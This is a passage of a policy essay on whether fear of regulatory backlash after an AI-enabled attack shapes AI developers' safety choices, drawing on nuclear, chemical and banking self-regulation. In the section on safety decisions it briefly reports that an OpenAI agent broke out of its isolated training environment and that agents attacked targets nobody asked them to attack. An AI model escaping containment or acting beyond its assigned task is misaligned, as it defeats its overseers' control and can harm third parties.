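An attack would also weaken a common reason for putting off a decision, because legislators could no longer call the danger speculative. In his essay on AI policy, Amodei mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

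In 2026, researchers who want a halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet. It must be likely, vivid, sudden and surprising, and it must come early enough for governments to act. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. The table applies these criteria to two kinds of attack.

| Criterion | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
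|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain, but AI has widened the range of people who could try | Yes, since it has happened without AI |
| Early enough | Doubtful, because the emergency could overwhelm governments | Probably |
| Vivid | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain, because people may get used to frequent small attacks |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's part in it is unusually large |
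| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Turns people against AI | Doubtful, because AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, because AI would help defend networks |
| Policy ready | Partly, in the bills before Congress | Partly, in the bills before Congress |

How vivid a cyberattack seems depends on what stops working. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a sophisticated attack that made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers across the region lined up for gasoline. By this measure, developers have more to fear from a crude attack that closes banks or gas stations than from a sophisticated one that few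 people notice.

The researchers concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces a response adequate to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. But a much less effective response can still cost a developer a lot of money. New safety rules after Three Mile Island would have cost utilities money even if they had prevented nothing. Whether a disaster comes early enough or surprises the experts also matters less to a developer's losses than to preventing a catastrophe. A costly backlash is therefore more likely than a successful warning shot, though both depend on whether people connect the attack with AI and whether they want less AI afterward.

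### Proving that AI helped

Investigators might never establish where an engineered pandemic came from. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and nobody knows for certain where the 1918 influenza began. Establishing whether AI had helped could be even harder, because a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of it.

A developer could search for the attackers' requests only if it had kept records of them. Companies tend to keep conversations longer when their systems flag them as dangerous, and a system that failed to refuse the requests might also have failed to flag them. The attackers could have divided the work among several accounts and several companies' models, so that no single conversation looked alarming. The developer might also prefer not to find anything. Fear of a backlash gives it a reason to prevent an attack, but also to keep fewer records and disclose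 less after one.

However, governments sometimes act without proof. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which can make pathogens more harmful or contagious. The dispute over COVID-19's origin was unresolved, but Trump had already concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory in China, and many people in his administration agreed. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and affected American scientists who had nothing to do with that laboratory. An unproven suspicion that AI had helped cause a pandemic could likewise lead to restrictions on AI developers years later, if a new government found it convincing.

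AI's part in a cyberattack is usually easier to detect. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which their code changed was a clear sign that they were using AI. Anthropic itself noticed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its product. Hackers now use AI so widely that it will probably have some part in the next major attack on infrastructure.

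That makes attribution easier and less damaging. If every serious hacker uses AI, just as they all use computers, people may stop regarding AI as the cause. They would be more likely to blame a developer if the attackers were amateurs who could not have carried out the attack without the model.

### Anger that becomes a demand for AI

An attack could also persuade people that they need more AI. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it argued for continuing to develop models that can be used this way because the same abilities make them crucial for defense. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both repeated the argument on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists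 defense against cyber threats among the reasons to keep building smarter AI.

Developers stand to benefit from this argument, but officials have found it persuasive too. South Korean regulators considered loosening network rules so that banks could defend themselves with AI. The US government tried to strengthen defenses after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Within a month, it ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks and name someone responsible for security. President Biden also ordered stricter security standards for software sold to the government.

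If a hostile state carried out the attack, people might hardly think about the developer. A cyberattack on the American power grid would probably come during a wider confrontation, when the government would want its AI companies working at full speed. A lone attacker would draw less of the public's anger, so more of it would fall on the company whose model had helped.

But a government can fund AI for defense and restrict its development at the same time, as the US government did with anthrax after 2001, when it tightened access while paying for more research. The argument for AI as a defense also depends on the defenses working. It would sound reasonable after one blackout, but after a third, voters might reasonably ask why the promised protection kept failing and conclude that attackers were gaining more from AI than defenders were.

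The argument is also stronger against a halt than against licensing. Defenders need access to capable models, but companies can provide it without selling the same models to anonymous customers. A government that believed in AI defenses might well let hospitals, banks and utilities use the best models and make everyone else wait. That would protect the country, but developers would lose much of their market.

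### What an international agreement would need

A moratorium in one country could shift business to developers elsewhere, so the industry as a whole would probably suffer its largest losses only if governments reached an agreement. Past disasters have led to such agreements when five conditions were met: a capable international institution, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with shared interests, and a ready solution.

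Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Fallout crossed Europe and clearly came from a Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions. These required countries to warn one another about accidents and made it easier to send help, but did not limit the building of reactors. After Fukushima, an accident with the same severity rating, the agency's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

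The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted an industry by phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Producers had fought regulation for a decade, but DuPont, the largest of them, dropped its opposition once it had profitable substitutes to sell. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell.

COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and gave it no direct means of enforcement.

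AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States and China each fear that the other would gain from a halt. A pandemic would meet the condition of cross-border harm, but its cause might stay in dispute. A cyberattack on one country's grid might have a clearer cause but harm no other country. If there is an early agreement, it will probably resemble the Chernobyl conventions. Amodei noted that the White House has already taken steps toward an incident hotline with China. Sharing warnings would place very little burden on developers, so most of what they have to fear from an attack would come from national governments.

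### Rehearsing the day after

Curi (2026) reported on October 9 in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry thought it would come within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

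The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in November that it was only a matter of time before AI caused a Chernobyl-style catastrophe, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026).

Large companies often plan for disasters, but Curi thought this planning was different because many leading researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the report, since a company can rehearse events it considers uncertain while some of its executives privately think they are inevitable.

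The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections, as they did a month later, and would move quickly to shut down AI after an attack. But Curi reported that they also saw serious obstacles:

- Members of an aging Congress might not understand the technology well enough to act.
- The economy depends so heavily on building AI infrastructure that slowing it could do great harm.
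- People could still download and misuse open-weight models after a shutdown.
- Democrats disagree among themselves about what to do.

These obstacles may be real, but executives also have an incentive to believe in them. The obstacles mostly apply to a complete shutdown. None would prevent Congress from requiring a license for new models, and the companies' lobbyists could show an inexperienced legislator how to write the law. Some measures, such as a bill to require a kill switch for advanced AI, already have support from both parties and parts of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

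The economic obstacle to a halt may also shrink. AI shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, and if the building boom ended for other reasons, a halt would do less economic damage. Legislators might then see AI developers more as failing companies than as the support of the economy.

A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put aside party differences in a real crisis, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and during COVID-19. But in both cases, the parties quickly agreed to spend money. Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue in October 2008, while stricter rules for banks took until July 2010 and passed with hardly any Republican votes. The aide's examples suggest that Congress would quickly aid the economy after an attack, as it did when it rescued the airlines after September 11, but would regulate more slowly and with less agreement between the parties.

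According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on a race to educate members of Congress. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the policies that leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe. This is very close to what Kingdon would advise, since if the solution has to exist before the crisis, those who write it in advance have an advantage.

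### Safer models or gentler laws

A developer can lower the expected cost of a backlash with safeguards, which make an attack less likely, or with lobbying, which can make harsh rules less likely after an attack and can be the better investment.

Suppose that in the coming year a developer's model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack, and other sources independently have an 8 percent chance. An attack from any source has a 50 percent chance of leading to rules that would cost the developer $100 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk from its own model saves the developer about $0.46 billion on average. Lobbying that cuts the chance of these rules after an attack to 40 percent saves about $0.98 billion, because it helps no matter whose model the attackers use.

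If other sources instead have a 90 percent chance of causing an attack, the safeguard is worth only $50 million, while the lobbying is worth about $9 billion. An executive who thinks an attack is nearly inevitable, as many apparently do, has a much stronger financial reason to spend on lobbying than on safeguards. The difference is smaller if the government would punish the responsible company more than the others, if victims could sue it, or if a second attack would bring a much harsher response than the first.

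The congressional briefings that Curi described clearly count as lobbying. They might lead to better laws, but they do nothing to stop an attacker in the meantime.

AI companies and their investors also try to influence legislation through campaign spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Because these companies and investors were funding opposing sides, their spending does not show that the whole industry fears regulation. They would also have had reasons to spend this money if nobody expected an attack, since ordinary legislation can cost them billions.

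In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments in *The case for targeted regulation* to act within eighteen months, warning that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress without preventing harm. It wanted a simple, narrowly focused law that would require developers to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, provide a way to verify them, and reward good security. No federal law of this kind had passed when the eighteen months ended in the spring of 2026.

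Here Anthropic comes close to saying that it fears a hasty backlash. Its remedy was to get moderate rules in place first. The rules might also have prevented attacks, because they would have pushed every developer toward better testing and security. But they would have required little change from Anthropic, which presented its own safety policy as the prototype.

### The proposals of November 30

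On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

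A law like this would make attacks less likely by binding Anthropic's competitors, whose failures could bring a backlash against Anthropic too. It would also give Congress a plan short of a shutdown to adopt after an attack. Critics have pointed to a further benefit for the company. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

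Some of Amodei's requests suggest that he wasn't only trying to soften the response to an attack. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he opposed weakening existing liability, didn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits, and wanted states to remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas. A company that cared only about its losses after an attack would ask for the opposite, as gun makers did. But Amodei did want courts to divide responsibility by fault, which might leave most of the blame for a deliberate attack with the attacker. That would be cheaper for developers than the strict liability that some legal scholars favor.

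Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan is mainly about keeping control of future systems. It would do little to stop someone from attacking a power grid with a model already on sale, so it is weak evidence of concern about misuse.

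Both proposals came after the Democrats' victory earlier that month, but Amodei and Altman had each called for common standards or a slower pace in September, before the election results were known. The elections may still have influenced when they published the details and how much they offered.

### Whether fear of a backlash has changed safety decisions

Developers give up little by making proposals until somebody enacts them, so their actual sacrifices are better evidence. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because one of its agents had broken out of the isolated environment used for training. According to Constantin, the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost." State and federal officials were already asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in by then, and their questions probably had some influence on the decision. But OpenAI also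 had an engineering reason to stop, since it needed to find out why it had lost control of the agent.

Anthropic delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

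The argument from backlash predicts that developers will take precautions such as better security for model weights, because thieves could strip a stolen model of its safeguards and use it in an attack. But Amodei did not give fear of regulation as a reason. He might not admit it if it were, since a company gets more credit for acting on principle. He also announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when reassuring investors and the public was especially important.

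In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The delay may also be a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it sounds, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and the company may be able to make up much of the lost time later.

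Amodei credited different pressures with changing companies' behavior. He wrote that when recruits chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, which soon took more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. If he is right, an AI company may improve its safeguards mainly to hire good researchers, and a higher risk of regulation would make little difference.

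The Hugging Face break-in does seem to have changed Dario Amodei's thinking. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he gave two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September: AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But in this account, the incident worried him because of what it revealed about the technology, and it could have worried a chief executive who expected no political reaction for the same reason.

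The most awkward evidence for the argument is a conversation the computer scientist Stuart Russell has publicly described. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster." The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was that governments never stepped in. Russell told a similar story at a conference in New Delhi, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

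The story is secondhand and the executive is anonymous. If it is accurate, at least one chief executive sees regulation after a disaster as a relief. Russell's explanation was that if a company refused on its own to release its next system until it had solved the problem of control, it would go out of business or its investors would replace the chief executive. Rules for everyone would remove that pressure. An executive who thinks this way may still want to avoid a disaster for the sake of its victims, but not out of fear of the regulation that would follow.

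Stronger evidence would have to separate fear of regulation from the other reasons a company is careful. Maxwell and colleagues did this for chemical companies by comparing states where the threat of regulation differed. Researchers have little to compare among frontier developers, because there are few of them, they sell the same models everywhere, and they face much the same threats at the same time. If California's lawsuit forces OpenAI to produce its internal messages from the summer and fall of 2026, those could show whether the people who decided to pause training were discussing Congress or only the escaped agent.

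## Industries that tried to control their careless members

A careful AI developer could lose a lot of money in a backlash that a careless one causes. It could not prevent this by improving its own safeguards, but it could join with competitors to hold every developer to a common standard. Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and banks have tried something similar, with very different results.

### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

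American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every utility with a reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities had come to believe that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO sends teams of inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, to watch each plant's staff at work and rate the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees described a yearly meeting where INPO's president showed them to all the chief executives, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among peers who could see the result.

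Embarrassment did not always work. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about problems at its Peach Bottom plant, but the company ignored the warnings. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites Rees's account of the case as evidence that INPO has considerable power. But the NRC had already closed the plant, so INPO probably owed much of that power to the government.

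Insurance also gives INPO power over utilities. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for cleaning up after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, sells this coverage. Trout notes that the insurer's members must belong to INPO. A utility that quit INPO would therefore risk losing the insurance it needs to run its reactors.

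Plant performance improved after INPO began. In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running nonstop at full power. By 2000 the figure was about 88 percent, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO's effect is hard to separate from other causes. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to keep their plants running. Because every utility joined, researchers have no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

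A nuclear plant with high output can also have dangerous faults that go unnoticed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's thick steel lid. The owner had put off an inspection to keep the plant running, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

### One bill for every reactor

Nuclear utilities also share the cost of compensating the public for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government. Congress decided in 1975 to replace the government's share with charges on the industry, and by November 1982 there were enough large reactors for the charges to replace it completely, according to a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

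The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

- Private insurance covers the first $500 million of harm from an accident at any site.
- If the harm is greater, every reactor's owner pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the system, this provides about $15 billion.
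- If that may not be enough, a court can lead to a further charge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

Together these come to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at a plant it didn't run. No utility has ever had to pay this charge. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million of private coverage at the time.

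Sharing the bill for an accident in principle gives each utility a reason to police the others, but fear of losing their licenses or public acceptance of nuclear power was probably a much stronger motive for setting up INPO. Utilities had already agreed to share the bill before Three Mile Island, and they set up INPO only after the accident. At that time, the most they could owe was $5 million per reactor.

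An equal charge also does little to make a utility improve its own plant. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modeled how long a utility would wait before installing a new safety system. They assumed that a reactor had a 0.03 percent chance of an accident each year and that the system would cut that chance by a tenth. With a charge of $5 million per reactor, the utility would wait 3.81 years. Raising the charge to $65 million only shortened the wait to 3.58 years. If utilities that installed the system also got a 30 percent discount on the $65 million charge, the wait fell to 1.65 years.

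The discount is worth far more to the utility than the charges it avoids by making its own plant safer. The system lowers the chance of an accident at that plant by 0.003 percentage points, which saves about $2,000 a year in expected charges. The discount is worth $19.5 million if any plant has an accident. With 100 reactors, the chance that at least one has an accident is about 3 percent a year, so the discount is worth about $585,000 a year on average.

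Private insurers charge riskier nuclear plants more. In 1987 they could lower a plant's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent, depending on its safety performance. But the average site's premium is still only about $1.5 million a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers try hard to price the risk at each site, although limits on their policies protect them from the largest losses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that the Price-Anderson Act largely freed individual operators from liability for damage beyond their plants.

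Because utilities share the bill, each has a reason to support inspections of everyone else's plants. Each also has some reason to free ride, since its own extra care saves it very little. INPO's inspections help to make up for that weak incentive. If AI developers had to share the cost of an attack, the careful ones would similarly need a discount for good safeguards, or a way to make careless developers adopt them.

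### Chemical companies that reported on themselves

American chemical companies started the Responsible Care program after the Bhopal disaster, and its members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution. King and Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies.

"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions", a 2000 study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, found that companies with higher emissions were generally more likely to join. Once in the program, members cut their emissions no faster than comparable companies outside it, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. For most of the 1990s members reported on their own progress, and the trade association had never expelled one for breaking the program's codes.

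A polluter could benefit from joining a program without changing anything. Lenox explained that membership can work like insurance, because a company facing a lawsuit can point out that it followed the same practices as its peers. The company may then feel freer to take risks. Companies with the most to hide gain the most from this protection, so a program that doesn't screen its members can attract the firms it was supposed to reform.

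Members may have become better at preventing explosions even though they released as much pollution as before. The trade association also began requiring outside certification in 2005, so these results don't describe the later program. Still, King found it disturbing that investors became less worried about accidents at other companies once Responsible Care began, while members polluted as much as before. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes him as saying that scholars fear such programs "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators."

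### Banks that could expel a member

Nineteenth-century banks shared a danger much like the one AI developers face. Depositors could not tell which banks were sound, so when one failed, they rushed to withdraw their money from others too. New York banks founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 to settle checks with one another. Yue and Ingram studied how it came to control the risk of these bank runs.

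At first the Clearing House pooled its members' reserves during a panic. Pooling gave careful banks no benefit and let reckless ones take bigger risks at their expense. From the 1870s the Clearing House let a bank short of cash borrow certificates, which other members accepted in place of cash when they settled checks. The borrower could then pay its depositors, but it owed the lending banks 6 to 10 percent interest. Unlike Price-Anderson's equal charge, this interest fell only on the banks that needed help.

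The Clearing House combined the loans with strict supervision. Members had to hold large reserves and report their financial condition every week, and the association could audit their books at any time. It could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. The association had only 50 to 60 members, all in the same city, so bankers knew one another and could judge the value of one another's assets.

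Yue and Ingram report that membership in the Clearing House lowered a bank's failure rate by 56 percent, after allowing for differences between banks that joined and banks that did not. Failures also became less common among Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole, so outsiders benefited without having to follow the rules. The failure rate under the Clearing House was no higher than under government regulation after 1914.

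The Clearing House's power to exclude also did harm. Trust companies, which had begun to compete with banks for deposits and loans, could not join. When they ran into trouble in the panic of 1907, the Clearing House refused to help them, and the crisis became much worse. The banks had protected one another from ordinary failures, but public anger over the panic helped reformers replace their private control with the Federal Reserve.

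### What a club must be able to take away

The table compares these programs with the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Program | Members | Inspection | Punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Regular visits by outside teams | Pressure on executives, possible loss of insurance | Better performance, though INPO's share is uncertain |
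| New York Clearing House | 50 to 60 local banks | Weekly reports and audits | Suspension or expulsion | Failure rate 56% lower for members |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Chemical companies in one trade association | Self-reporting | No expulsions | Emissions fell no faster |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Auditors that the companies hire | None announced | Too early to judge |

A small membership and regular inspections seem to help. INPO also had a strong regulator behind it, but the Clearing House did well for decades without one, so a regulator may not always be necessary. Both organizations had some control over something their members could not do without. Banks needed to settle checks and borrow in a panic, and utilities needed insurance and a license. Responsible Care had no such control, so chemical companies could ignore its codes and keep making chemicals.

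The Frontier Model Forum, the main association of frontier developers, resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to support safety research, develop good practices and share information. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members later agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses in their models, which can help a careful developer fix a problem that another has found. But the founders did not give the forum power to inspect a member's models or keep them off the market.

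The White House accord adds outside audits but is voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a path toward an industry standard, though one with open questions. According to *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026), the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The history of Responsible Care supports this.

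In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj recommended the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI. He also called AI companies hostages of one another, but partly for a different reason. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow.

Competition makes the nuclear utilities' approach harder for AI developers to copy. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so a utility lost nothing by helping another run its reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let a competitor's engineers examine their unreleased models. Yue and Ingram describe how California clothing companies tried to form an alliance after a sweatshop scandal in 1995, but failed because competitors suspected the organizers of seeking an advantage. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem if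 AI developers trusted them to keep secrets.

### Audits, insurance and licenses

Auditors can provide the inspection that the Frontier Model Forum lacks, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Gabriel Weil raised this objection in the online magazine AI Frontiers and proposed mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money.

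Trout proposed making developers liable for catastrophic harm whether or not they were at fault, up to a high limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. The insurance would turn a distant and uncertain loss into a yearly premium. It would also counter a bias in the market, since the developers that take the most risks may be the ones that most underestimate them. Trout expected insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and to inspect developers and push for stricter rules.

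Few insurers seem ready for this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents to help insurers estimate losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident, a dispute that would arise after an attack in which AI's role was unclear.

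*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests making up for the lack of past AI disasters by copying a federal program for terrorism insurance. Once a year, the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what they would lose. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

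Such an exercise would help show how much coverage developers need. It would not show which developers are careless, because insurers assume an attack has happened and estimate the damage. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is or how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that an AI catastrophe might be much larger than the attacks in these exercises, or set off others.

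Premiums would have to depend on some other measure of each developer's safety. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes one for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent score of its safety practices. This is close to the discount in Dubin and Rothwell's model, and it would reward a developer for its safeguards every year, even if no attack ever happened. The score would have to be accurate, because developers would otherwise spend money on whatever raised it, much as chemical companies joined Responsible Care for the protection that membership gave them.

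Under a licensing system, a regulator could withhold a company's license after a bad audit, and an industry body could still do much of the technical work. INPO works this way with the NRC, and the arrangement might suit AI, where companies know far more about their models than officials do. It would also carry the risk King described, that officials might trust the industry body's judgment too much.

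### Antitrust law

The Clearing House could expel a bank when the law put few limits on agreements among competitors, but American antitrust law is now much stricter. Lenox wrote that companies may not jointly boycott a competitor or raise its costs, and that fines within a voluntary program are likely to worry regulators. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave. If the leading AI developers and cloud companies agreed to stop selling computing power to a careless start-up, the start-up could sue them and might well win.

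These limits exist for a good reason. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argued that AI giants would love to stop competing with one another, and that talk of superintelligence could win them an exemption from antitrust law. This objection is strongest against agreements to slow development, which would protect the leaders' profits most directly. It is weaker against a common test for whether a model helps people make pathogens, although established companies could design even that test so that start-ups struggled to afford it. The treatment of trust companies in 1907 shows that this danger is real.

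Yue and Ingram suggested independent certification or partnership with the government as ways around the antitrust problem. Mandatory insurance or licensing would also avoid it, because the government, rather than an agreement among companies, would exclude careless developers.

### Developers outside the club

A club is worth less to its members if outsiders can cause the same backlash. In the earlier example, a backlash would cost each of five developers $100 billion, and none would pay $3 billion alone for a safeguard that cut its own chance of causing one from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a club makes all five adopt the safeguard, the chance that any of them causes a backlash falls from about 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent, and each member's expected loss falls by about $4.7 billion. If outsiders have a 40 percent chance of causing the backlash anyway, each member's expected loss falls by only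 about $2.8 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Foreign developers are the hardest outsiders to bring in. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review one another's plants. But the association could not close a plant. Tepco was a member, yet its defenses at Fukushima were still far too low when the tsunami hit. Chinese AI developers would have less reason to join such a body than Soviet nuclear operators had, because they might gain customers from an American backlash.

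Open-weight models are also a problem among the companies that signed the White House accord. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published a letter calling for wider use of these models, and Nvidia and Meta later signed the accord. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter by early August, according to *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026).

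INPO's inspectors can return to a reactor and demand repairs, but nobody can repair every copy of a model after its developer has published the weights. Auditors would therefore have to test an open-weight model before its release and assume that attackers will remove its safeguards. A developer might then have to keep its most dangerous models closed, and the companies that signed the July letter would probably resist that.
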